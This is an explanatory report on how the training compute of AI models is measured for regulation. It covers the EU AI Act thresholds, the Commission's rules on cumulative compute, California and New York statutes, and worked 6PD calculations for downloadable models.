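# Measuring the training compute of AI models distributed through software libraries

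## What training compute is, and what changes when a model is downloaded

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. European Union lawmakers use it to sort models into groups, with heavier duties for the companies behind the largest. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Totals for current models have more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

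Developers distribute some models as files. A programmer installs a software library, the library downloads the model, and the model then runs on the programmer's own machine. Other models stay on their developer's servers, and users send them requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program requests a result from another. The same arithmetic gives the training compute of both kinds, but they differ in how much of that arithmetic an outsider can do and in who may continue training the model after its release.

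### Parameters, tokens and operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a set structure, called an architecture. During training, the developer feeds the model a large amount of data, and software adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the model's predictions. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing each training token takes about six operations per parameter, a rule of thumb that works for many large language models.

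One worked case in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 600 million × 36 trillion, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

A count of operations differs from a speed, though the abbreviations look alike. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is then the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler use the example of one Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Training the 600-million-parameter model in a week would have required nearly 700 such chips at that speed. But Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*,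 a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that language-model training typically reaches only 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, so it would have needed well over a thousand.

Answering users' questions also takes operations. Engineers call this inference, and it does not count toward training compute. The one disputed exception is generating text for use as training data. A popular model may use far more operations for inference than it did for training, but downloads and API requests add nothing to its training compute.

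### Why lawmakers count operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first measure with a compute threshold. It required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The main early threshold law still in place is the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2024.

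Much of the appeal of training compute is that it can be estimated before a model is finished. A regulator who wants to examine powerful models before the public uses them cannot wait for tests of the finished model or for user numbers. Compute is available earlier because a developer has to plan a large training run and set aside chips for it. According to recital 112 of the AI Act (recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law), providers can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Act defines a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission expects providers to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run, the long initial run that builds a model's general abilities. At that point, a provider may not have decided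 whether to sell access to the model or publish its files.

Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so the Commission could set one threshold instead of separate ones for model size and data. Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage because a high threshold exempts small developers who could never afford to reach it.

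Training compute is more loosely linked to what a model can do. Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink steadily as training compute grows, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. Better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so the same number of operations achieves more each year. A little extra training can also improve a model considerably. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a standard test of mathematical reasoning after further training that used about 2 percent of the original compute.

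Critics of thresholds, including the researcher Sara Hooker, have argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and the Commission itself concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, to identify models for regulators to examine, and that closer evaluation should determine what the developer must do. That seems the most defensible reading, and it means that compute belongs in the law mainly because developers can know it early and with little effort, and much less because it predicts harm.

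### The routes to market and their equal treatment

A software package may contain a model's files, or only code that downloads them at first use. Transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face, normally downloads them. The programmer names a model, and the library fetches it from Hugging Face's hub, a public website where developers upload their work. People can also download files from such a hub manually, or a provider can give them a physical copy, such as on a disk. With an API, the files stay on the provider's servers, and users only send requests and receive answers.

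The EU's AI Act treats all these routes the same. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do many different kinds of task, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Recital 97 lists libraries, APIs, direct download and physical copies. The European Commission's guidelines expand the recital into nine examples, the first of which is a software library or package. The others are APIs, public hubs, physical copies, cloud services, copies on a customer's own infrastructure, web chatbots, mobile apps, and certain internal uses that affect other people.

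A model that a library fetches from a hub seems to fit two of these entries at once, but the choice between them makes no legal difference. Supply free of charge also counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The duties fall on the developer who uploads the model, and hosting the repository does not make a company the model's provider. Placing on the market means the first supply in the Union, so a provider that opens an API in spring and publishes the same model's files in autumn has placed the model on the market only once.

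Three amounts of compute matter under the EU rules:

- 10^23 FLOP. Above this amount, a model that can generate text, speech, or images or video from text is probably a general-purpose AI model. The Commission chose the figure as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. It is an indication only: a model that does nothing except transcribe speech falls outside the category even at 10^24.
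- 10^25 FLOP. Above this amount, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. One A100 at full speed would need about a thousand years to perform so many operations.
- One third of the original model's training compute. Someone other than the provider who modifies a model with more compute than this becomes, as a rule, the provider of the modified model.

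The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission can adjust. This threshold applies to cumulative training compute, a broader measure that includes other work meant to raise a model's capabilities before release, though exactly what it covers is open to dispute. The other two thresholds come from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers but are the basis for its enforcement. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026.

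Downloadable models fall on both sides of the highest threshold. Using a simple calculation, Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B, whose files Meta publishes, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A provider's duties depend on the model's licence, but not on the channel that distributes it. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information, it need not draw up the technical documentation that other providers must keep for regulators, unless the model poses systemic risk. Erben and colleagues point out that this documentation must include the computing resources used for training. A public library can therefore contain a model whose provider never had to record its training compute. Many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do not qualify for this exemption. A model is disqualified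 if its licence allows only research use or requires companies with many users to obtain a further licence.

### What outsiders can see

Analysts can calculate training compute from the model's structure, using the number of parameters and training tokens, or from the hardware, using the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. The provider can know all of these figures however it distributes the model, but what anyone else can find out depends a good deal on the distribution channel.

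A user who downloads a model can count the parameters in its files and read the architecture from the accompanying code, but the download usually doesn't include the number of training tokens. The European Commission notes that even a free and open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. This is a serious gap because developers of similar models use very different amounts of data. The Commission examined eight models, most of them with between one and four billion parameters. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the lowest training compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model with 1 billion parameters had the highest, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

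Hardware figures are available only when a developer chooses to publish them. For two of the eight models, the Commission took the chip hours from model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models. One card listed 200,000 hours on A100 chips, and the other listed 370,000 hours on the faster H100. The Commission still had to assume that the chips ran at half their peak speed.

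Outsiders often have none of these inputs for an API model. Erben and colleagues explain that developers may regard architecture and dataset size as proprietary, and tend to be somewhat less protective of hardware details. Regulators can demand documents but have little independent evidence to check them against. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that compute rules in the EU and the United States, like the UK's voluntary approach, rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking them. The files of a downloadable model are thus one of the few pieces of evidence outsiders can inspect without asking the provider.

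How a model is distributed also affects where later training happens. Some API providers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. This training runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can log it. The Commission suggests that in such cases, control over the model's parameters may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. Someone who has downloaded the files can train the model on any suitable machine, tell nobody, and upload the result under a new name. Other people can then do the same to that version. Adding up the compute behind the latest version may require tracing a series of modifiers who kept no record of how much they used.

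The table compares the two channels from the position of someone outside the provider.

| | API access | Library or hub download |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Known only if the provider publishes it | Anyone can count the parameters in the files |
| Architecture | Known only if the provider publishes it | Visible in the files and code |
| Token count | Known only if the provider publishes it | Known only if the provider publishes it; the parameters do not show it |
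| Chip hours | Known to the provider and any cloud company that rented out the chips | The same, though some model cards give the figure |
| Later modification | Runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can log it | Runs on users' own machines, out of the provider's sight |
| Versions in circulation | The provider decides which versions to serve and can withdraw them | Nobody has a full count; hubs show only the versions that people upload |

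Only the changes in the first two rows help someone who downloads a model. Those in the last two make its training compute harder to measure, and they matter most when many people have altered the model.

### Why no method was settled

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standardised method for measuring a model's training compute. Much of the earlier research had tracked the growth of compute, about fourfold a year, and they did not consider the exact details of a method critical at that rate of growth. Estimates usually covered only the final pre-training run, whereas EU legislators chose the wider cumulative count. Few developers published the details that a common method would need. In July 2025 the European Commission described two approaches, one based on the model's structure and the other on the hardware used to train it, and let providers use any method they judge accurate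 to within 30 percent.

The Commission's guidelines contain no separate method for models distributed through software libraries. A provider that publishes a model in a software package estimates its training compute the same way, and with the same margin of error, as one that offers its model only through an API.

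## Deciding which computation counts

A provider has to decide which operations to include in the total. This choice made little difference when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Developers now also use compute to write training text with other models, to train small models to imitate large ones, and to build models that grade answers. In an extreme case, counting this work can raise the total by a factor of more than a hundred.

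### Two definitions in one annex

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", meaning the operations that adjust the model's own parameters. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is the cumulative compute. A provider therefore compares the narrower figure with the 10^23 threshold and the cumulative figure with the 10^25 threshold.

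The wide definition rests on recital 111 of the Act. Cumulative compute includes the compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and the recital gives three examples: pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning. The Commission thought a complete list impossible because methods vary widely and change quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

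The narrow and wide definitions give the same figure for a model trained in a single run on text that people wrote, but different figures when other models help with the training. Anyone can roughly calculate the narrow figure from the number of parameters and training tokens. The extra compute in the wide figure leaves no obvious trace in the files that a software library downloads. Even with all of a model's parameters, a researcher usually cannot tell how much of its training text another model generated, or how much more generated text the developer discarded.

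Even the narrow definition is unclear about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment clearly counts. Producing the answers changes no parameters, but the adjustment depends on it, and the annex doesn't specify whether this is a direct contribution. Under the wide definition, both steps count because the general rule covers them.

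### What the Commission includes and exempts

If a model trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, the provider counts the forward passes (single runs of a model from input to output) that generated the data, including those that produced rejected samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to select those ten.

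The Commission also includes the compute behind parameters that a developer takes from existing models, whether by merging or averaging several models or by using one model's parameters as the starting point for another. It gives no separate reason for this, but the general rule justifies it, since the inherited parameters account for most of the new model's abilities. Averaging two downloaded models takes very little computation, so without this provision the result could be recorded as a model trained with almost no compute.

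The annex then lists compute that providers may leave out, and states that the list may change as the technology does. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. Model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are exempt because they are "purely diagnostic". If a developer later trains on its red-teaming transcripts, the compute used to produce them would therefore seem to count. Providers may also leave out calculations that are repeated only to save memory.

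Another exemption covers compute that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data. This departs somewhat from the recital, whose wording might include a failed experiment because the developer intended it to enhance the model's capabilities. The Commission instead considers whether the compute actually contributed to those capabilities.

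A failed experiment can be hard to distinguish from a rejected sample, and a provider will often decide which is which. When a developer generates fifty batches of text and uses one, the compute for the other 49 counts if they were candidates in a selection, but not if they were unsuccessful trials of a method. The operations may be identical in both cases, and only the developer's records could show which description is right.

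The two remaining exemptions concern other models that help with the training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the provider need not count the compute that trained the teacher. The provider also need not count the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission gives no reason for either exemption, but Erben and colleagues offer one that would explain both: nobody has a reliable way to work out how much the compute used for a helper model contributes to the main model's quality.

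That is a fair reason for not apportioning the teacher's compute, but the exemption leaves a lot of compute uncounted. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its student takes 10^24, the student's total includes only its own 10^24 and the compute used to run the teacher. The teacher's training clearly contributed to the student's capabilities, which makes this exemption the hardest to reconcile with the Commission's general rule.

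### Two other ways to draw the line

Erben and colleagues propose a shorter test for providers to apply to doubtful operations. An operation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The test separates work useful only to this model from work whose product could be used to train many other models.

They apply it to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so well over 99 percent of the compute went into producing the data. All of that compute counts, because the positions reflected how well the system played at that moment and would have been worth much less for training a different model.

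A harder case is Tülu 405B, a language model whose developer, AllenAI, published its training recipe. In one stage, AllenAI tuned the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which several models wrote and another graded. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce these pairs because any developer could reuse them. The tuning also required the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu gave to each answer. These are no use for training anything else, so Erben and colleagues include the compute used to calculate them. The counted part of the stage came to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

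The study's short definition of cumulative compute is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" in the final model. The Commission includes this compute in both of its counts, but only the narrow count, which it uses for ordinary models, is limited to it. The study's version of the wide count is therefore much closer to the Commission's narrow count.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had already published its own short set of principles in 2024. Its *Issue Brief* deals mainly with the training run and its by-products. It recommends that developers leave out discarded versions and branches, because information from them does not explicitly enter the final model. If developers combine several independently trained models and then train the combination further, the result counts as one model, and its total includes all the compute. A chat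 model and a separate safety filter that were never trained together count as two models with separate totals. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each foundation model in a given period, such as six months, so a company that uploads a dozen versions to a hub would not have to report on each one.

The table compares these two approaches with the Commission's wide count. Where the annex does not list an item, the cell shows what the general rule suggests.

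| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Counts if private, including rejected samples; exempt if public | Left out if other models could use it; counts if it depends on the model's current state | Not covered |
| Distillation: teacher's outputs | No entry; probably count | Count | Not covered |
| Distillation: teacher's training | Exempt | Left out if the teacher is already fixed; counts if teacher and student improve each other | Not covered |
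| Reward models | Training exempt; no entry for running them, which probably counts | Training left out if the reward model is already fixed; running it counts if its scores are specific to the model in training | Not covered |
| Merged models | Compute behind all the combined parameters counts | A shared base counts once, plus each model's own further training | All compute counts if the developer trains the combination further |
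| Failed runs | Exempt if they contribute only lessons for people | Left out | Left out |
| Evaluation | Exempt if purely diagnostic | Left out, because it does not feed into training | Not covered |

The three sources agree on failed runs but differ widely elsewhere. The Forum's brief doesn't cover four of the six subjects, including the techniques that have grown most since it was published.

The study's treatment of distillation doesn't clearly follow from its own test. It counts the computation that produces a teacher's "soft labels", which are probabilities for each possible answer. But if the teacher and the text are fixed, those probabilities don't depend on what the student has learned, and a developer could store them and train a second student on them. They therefore look like reusable data under the test's two questions. Erben and colleagues list the treatment of distillation among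 their unresolved problems.

The totals can differ more when a developer combines existing models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, into a single mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the component networks process each token. The Commission's approach would count at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest single figure, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because joining existing models mostly combines abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, but they know of no evidence that this would become common.

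When merged models share a base, adding their training totals counts the base's compute more than once. Suppose someone merges two models fine-tuned from the same base. The base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each fine-tuning took another 10^23. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the base once, as the study recommends, gives 8.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The annex does not mention this case, but the lower figure is surely right because the developer trained the base only once. Many models on a public hub descend from a few popular bases, so this could come up often.

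Sources differ on how much computation a provider may ignore as too small to matter. The Frontier Model Forum accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Erben and colleagues would excuse providers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent. The Commission makes no allowance for small items, but it allows a 30 percent margin of error for the whole estimate.

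Traditional fine-tuning uses little enough compute to fit within any of these allowances. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1 percent of the pre-training compute. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, mostly to improve reasoning. A small share of the compute can also have a large effect. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training and letting the model work longer on each answer. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the added training probably used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. With a 20 percent allowance, a provider could leave a stage like that untracked. Erben and colleagues recognize this risk and would let the regulator demand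 the compute figures for any technique that worried it.

### Publishing the data changes the count

These approaches differ most on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other models could use, for four reasons. A stored dataset keeps its value after the training run ends, so generating it is more like data collection than training. A company that buys a dataset shouldn't report less compute than one that generates the same text itself. Compute per sample also varies, since one developer may keep the best of ten samples and another the best of a hundred. And a dataset's history can be impossible to reconstruct. For example, 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute, helped to make UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of graded answers.

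Recital 111, however, explicitly names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to see how the Commission could have excluded an activity that legislators had used as an example. Never counting it would also let a developer shift effort from training to data generation and report less compute for an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small language model, took about 25 percent as much compute as its pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

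The Commission's compromise is to count private data and exempt public data. A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on that. A developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A private model with 70 billion parameters wrote all of the text, and the developer kept one sample in fifty, so the larger model wrote 100 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model only runs forwards and nothing adjusts it afterwards. The generation therefore took:

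2 × 70 billion × 100 trillion = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Generating the dataset took nearly 150 times as much compute as the training itself. While the dataset is private, the cumulative total is about 1.4 × 10^25, and the law presumes systemic risk if the model is general-purpose. If the developer publishes the dataset, the generation no longer counts, and the total for the same model falls to 9.6 × 10^22, below even the 10^23 threshold.

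The total depends mostly on the share of generated samples the developer rejects. If the developer had kept every sample, generation would have taken 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would have been under 4 × 10^23. Keeping one in ten, as in the Commission's example, brings the total to about 2.9 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25 only when the developer keeps fewer than about one sample in 35. Filtering such a large dataset this heavily goes far beyond the phi-4 case, so few developers are likely to see so large a difference in their totals. A smaller difference could still determine whether a model already near the threshold passes it.

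The annex leaves open several points that would decide the example, including whether the rejected samples count. A developer would normally publish only the text it used, which here is 2 percent of what the larger model wrote. On a strict reading, the exemption covers only the generation of public data, so the 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP used to generate the other 98 percent would stay in the total, and publication would barely reduce it. On a second reading, the rejected samples would not count, because the duty to count them applies when a model trains on data that is not publicly accessible, and publication would make this model's training data accessible. The second reading seems better, though the annex has no example to confirm it.

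The annex also doesn't set a date by which the data has to be public. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts, while a developer might not release its data until the model is ready. The annex doesn't specify whether a dataset is "publicly accessible" if people must register or accept a restrictive licence to download it.

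Under the narrow definition, this model's training compute is 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP whether or not the data is public. With private data, the two definitions therefore put the model above the threshold for systemic risk but slightly below the threshold for a general-purpose model, which is odd because only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model. But the European Commission accepts that a model below the lower threshold may, in exceptional cases, still qualify as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best output of a much larger one might well do so. A dispute about such a model would probably address its capabilities before its operation count.

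The Commission's reason for the exemption fits some developers better than others. A company that gathers text from the web often cannot tell which pages a model wrote, and it would be unreasonable to make it guess. A developer that generated the data itself knows which model it used and can log every run. If the Commission had limited the exemption to data made by others, however, the maker of a public dataset would have 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to report, while anyone who downloaded the dataset and trained the same model would have 9.6 × 10^22. Erben and colleagues object to this unequal treatment of makers and acquirers. Two identical models can have very different totals as long as any private generation counts.

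The exemption benefits developers who release their data anyway, as some open research groups do, because publishing more data lowers their legal compute count. A commercial provider might also publish its data to avoid the systemic-risk duties, but competitors could then use that data. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with roughly $7 million of training cost, and at that rate the developer in the example would be giving away data that cost about $10 million to make. Publication also doesn't guarantee that a provider avoids the duties, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, whatever its compute.

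Publishing the dataset reveals its token count, which a download normally lacks, so anyone can calculate the narrow total. But it also means the provider no longer has to count the compute used to generate the data, which is far larger. Publication does not contain the model's capabilities, since anyone with the dataset can then train an equivalent model with less than 10^23 FLOP.

### What American law counts

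The American definitions are shorter and specify less. The revoked Executive Order 14110 counted "integer or floating-point operations" but did not list what to include. Epoch AI says it counts pre-training and post-training (the later stages that refine a model) but not synthetic data.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces this definition. The total must include the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

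The statute names reinforcement learning, so the computation used to produce a model's answers during that stage presumably counts. This is less certain under the Commission's narrow definition. The statute also mentions integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the count by training with whole-number arithmetic. Every item on the statute's list is a way of training or changing a model, so the more natural reading excludes the generation of synthetic data, although a lawyer could argue that "shall include" leaves room for more. The statute does not specifically address teacher models, reward models or failed runs.

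The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered two kinds of model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, calculated for the final training run at average published cloud prices. The second was a model distilled from one of the first kind at a compute cost above $5 million. The bill's definition of distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the smaller model ended up with similar capabilities.

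This provision accounted for the teacher without requiring anyone to apportion its compute. A student fell under the law because of the teacher it was trained from, and its own operations mattered only for the $5 million floor. At Erben and colleagues' rate, that floor corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the 8-billion-parameter model in the example, which would cost about $70,000 to train, would have fallen far below it. The provision was aimed at large students of very large teachers, the models whose compute a plain operation count is most likely to understate.

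The replacement text for New York's law, which Senator Gounardes introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026), has California's 10^26 threshold and almost the same sentence about what compute to include. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the amendment removed the dollar threshold and the distillation provision, and that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can now push a model over the compute threshold when its original training run did not. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, so a hub that stores a model's files has no compute to count.

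The earlier example would stay below 10^26 FLOP in both states even if all the computation counted. With ten times as much training text and the same rejection rate, generating the text would take 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and training would take 9.6 × 10^23. On the natural reading of the two statutes, only the training computation counts, and it is about a hundredth of either law's threshold. Under the EU's rules, the same model would be far over the systemic-risk threshold if its data were private.

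California's definition may change, because the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it. The department must consider how simple the definition is to apply, whether developers can tell before training that it will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour counting only a short list of training stages. Including the compute used to generate synthetic data would bring the count closer to what makes a model capable, but the count would then depend on records that only the developer holds.

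## Calculating from the model's structure and training data

Once a provider has decided which operations count, it can calculate most of them by counting six operations per parameter per token. This gives C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. When the model processes a token, the software multiplies each parameter by a value from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total. The forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

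The software then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers to calculate how to reduce the error. This backward pass makes two calculations for each parameter. The first finds how the error would change if the parameter changed, which shows how to adjust it. The second finds how the error would change if the incoming value changed, which is used to calculate the adjustments in the layer before. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter, and the forward and backward passes together take 6.

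*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count, and the European Commission cites the paper for it. The formula leaves out small steps such as rescaling values between layers, which Erben and colleagues consider negligible. It also leaves out attention, the mechanism that compares each token with earlier ones. These comparisons multiply tokens' values by each other rather than by parameters, so the number of operations they require depends on the length of the text. The Commission offers the formula only for some large, dense language models, "dense" meaning that every parameter is used for every token. For other models, its general method is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

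### Finding the inputs for a downloaded model

A download normally includes weight files, which hold the parameters, and a configuration file, which lists dimensions such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. A short script can calculate the parameter count, P, by multiplying the height of each matrix by its width and adding up the results.

File size offers a quick check on a model's parameter count. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, takes up 758 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, that makes 379 billion parameters, which matches the report. The check fails if the files use a more compact number format. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, according to the engineering study *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). Assuming two bytes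 each would give well under half the correct count. Hubs also carry compressed copies of many models. Compressing a finished model makes its files smaller but does not change its training compute.

D cannot be worked out from the model's files, because the parameters take up the same space after one trillion training tokens as after thirty trillion. The developer may state it in the model card or technical report. *Kimi K3*, the card for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the number of parameters, layers and experts, as well as the number format, but no token count. Technical reports often give more detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report, gives 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger, though its abstract gives only "more than 32T".

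D, the number of training tokens, should include every token the model processed, counting repeats. One of the Commission's examples, Model G, went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the dataset's size alone would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^23 threshold, although the model's actual training compute is above the threshold. Some reports give the number of tokens per training step and the number of steps, which can be multiplied to get a total that includes repeats. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 33,554,432 tokens per step for 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens. It then processed another 1.9 trillion in a later stage, which a headline figure could easily omit.

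Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens and estimates that other recent tokenizers would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion. The 12.5 trillion figure is the right one for the formula, because those are the tokens the model processed.

### The Commission's small models

The Commission applied the formula to six language models.

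| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |

For Model A, the calculation is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = 7.5 × 10^22. Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C, but Model C trained on eleven times as much data, so Model A falls below the 10^23 threshold and Model C above it. Even if the estimate for Model A were 30 percent too low, the largest error the Commission allows, the true figure would be 9.8 × 10^22, slightly below the threshold. Model A would have reached the threshold with 4.4 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion.

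### Which parameters to count

In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters sit idle for any given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4*, has 384 specialised experts in each layer, and a routing step picks six of them for each token. Another expert works on every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but only 49 billion are active at a time. With 33 trillion training tokens, the choice between these two numbers decides the result:

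- Active parameters: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total parameters: 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP

For a mixture-of-experts model, the correct count is the number of active parameters, because idle parameters are not used in any multiplication. Erben and colleagues state this rule and also apply it to models that fix half their parameters at zero so that chips can skip them. The Commission's annex defines P as the total number of parameters and has no rule for mixtures of experts, but its general method counts the operations in each pass, which gives the same answer.

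The correct figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 percent below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Rounding in the published numbers is too small to close that gap, but the formula leaves out attention and all computation after pre-training. Computation equivalent to training on another trillion tokens would close it. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained the final model to imitate them. The Commission's exemption for distillation teachers might cover the specialists' training, but not the final model's. The cumulative total is therefore probably above 10^25, though the short formula is not enough to confirm it.

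A model can have more than one active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token to process a prompt and 16 billion to generate text. The 16 billion figure seems right for training, because the model learns by predicting the next token throughout the text, and each prediction uses the whole network. With 45 trillion tokens, that gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model also has 196 billion parameters in a separate memory that it uses sparingly, so they add very little computation even though they make the download larger.

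For small models, another question is whether to count embeddings as parameters. A model starts by looking up each token in a table, the input embedding, and ends by multiplying its result by an output matrix to score every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of their parameter count, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) still does. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that another influential study, Chinchilla, counted both. The Commission's annex is slightly inconsistent, because it defines P as the total number of parameters but describes 6PD in a footnote as the compute without embeddings.

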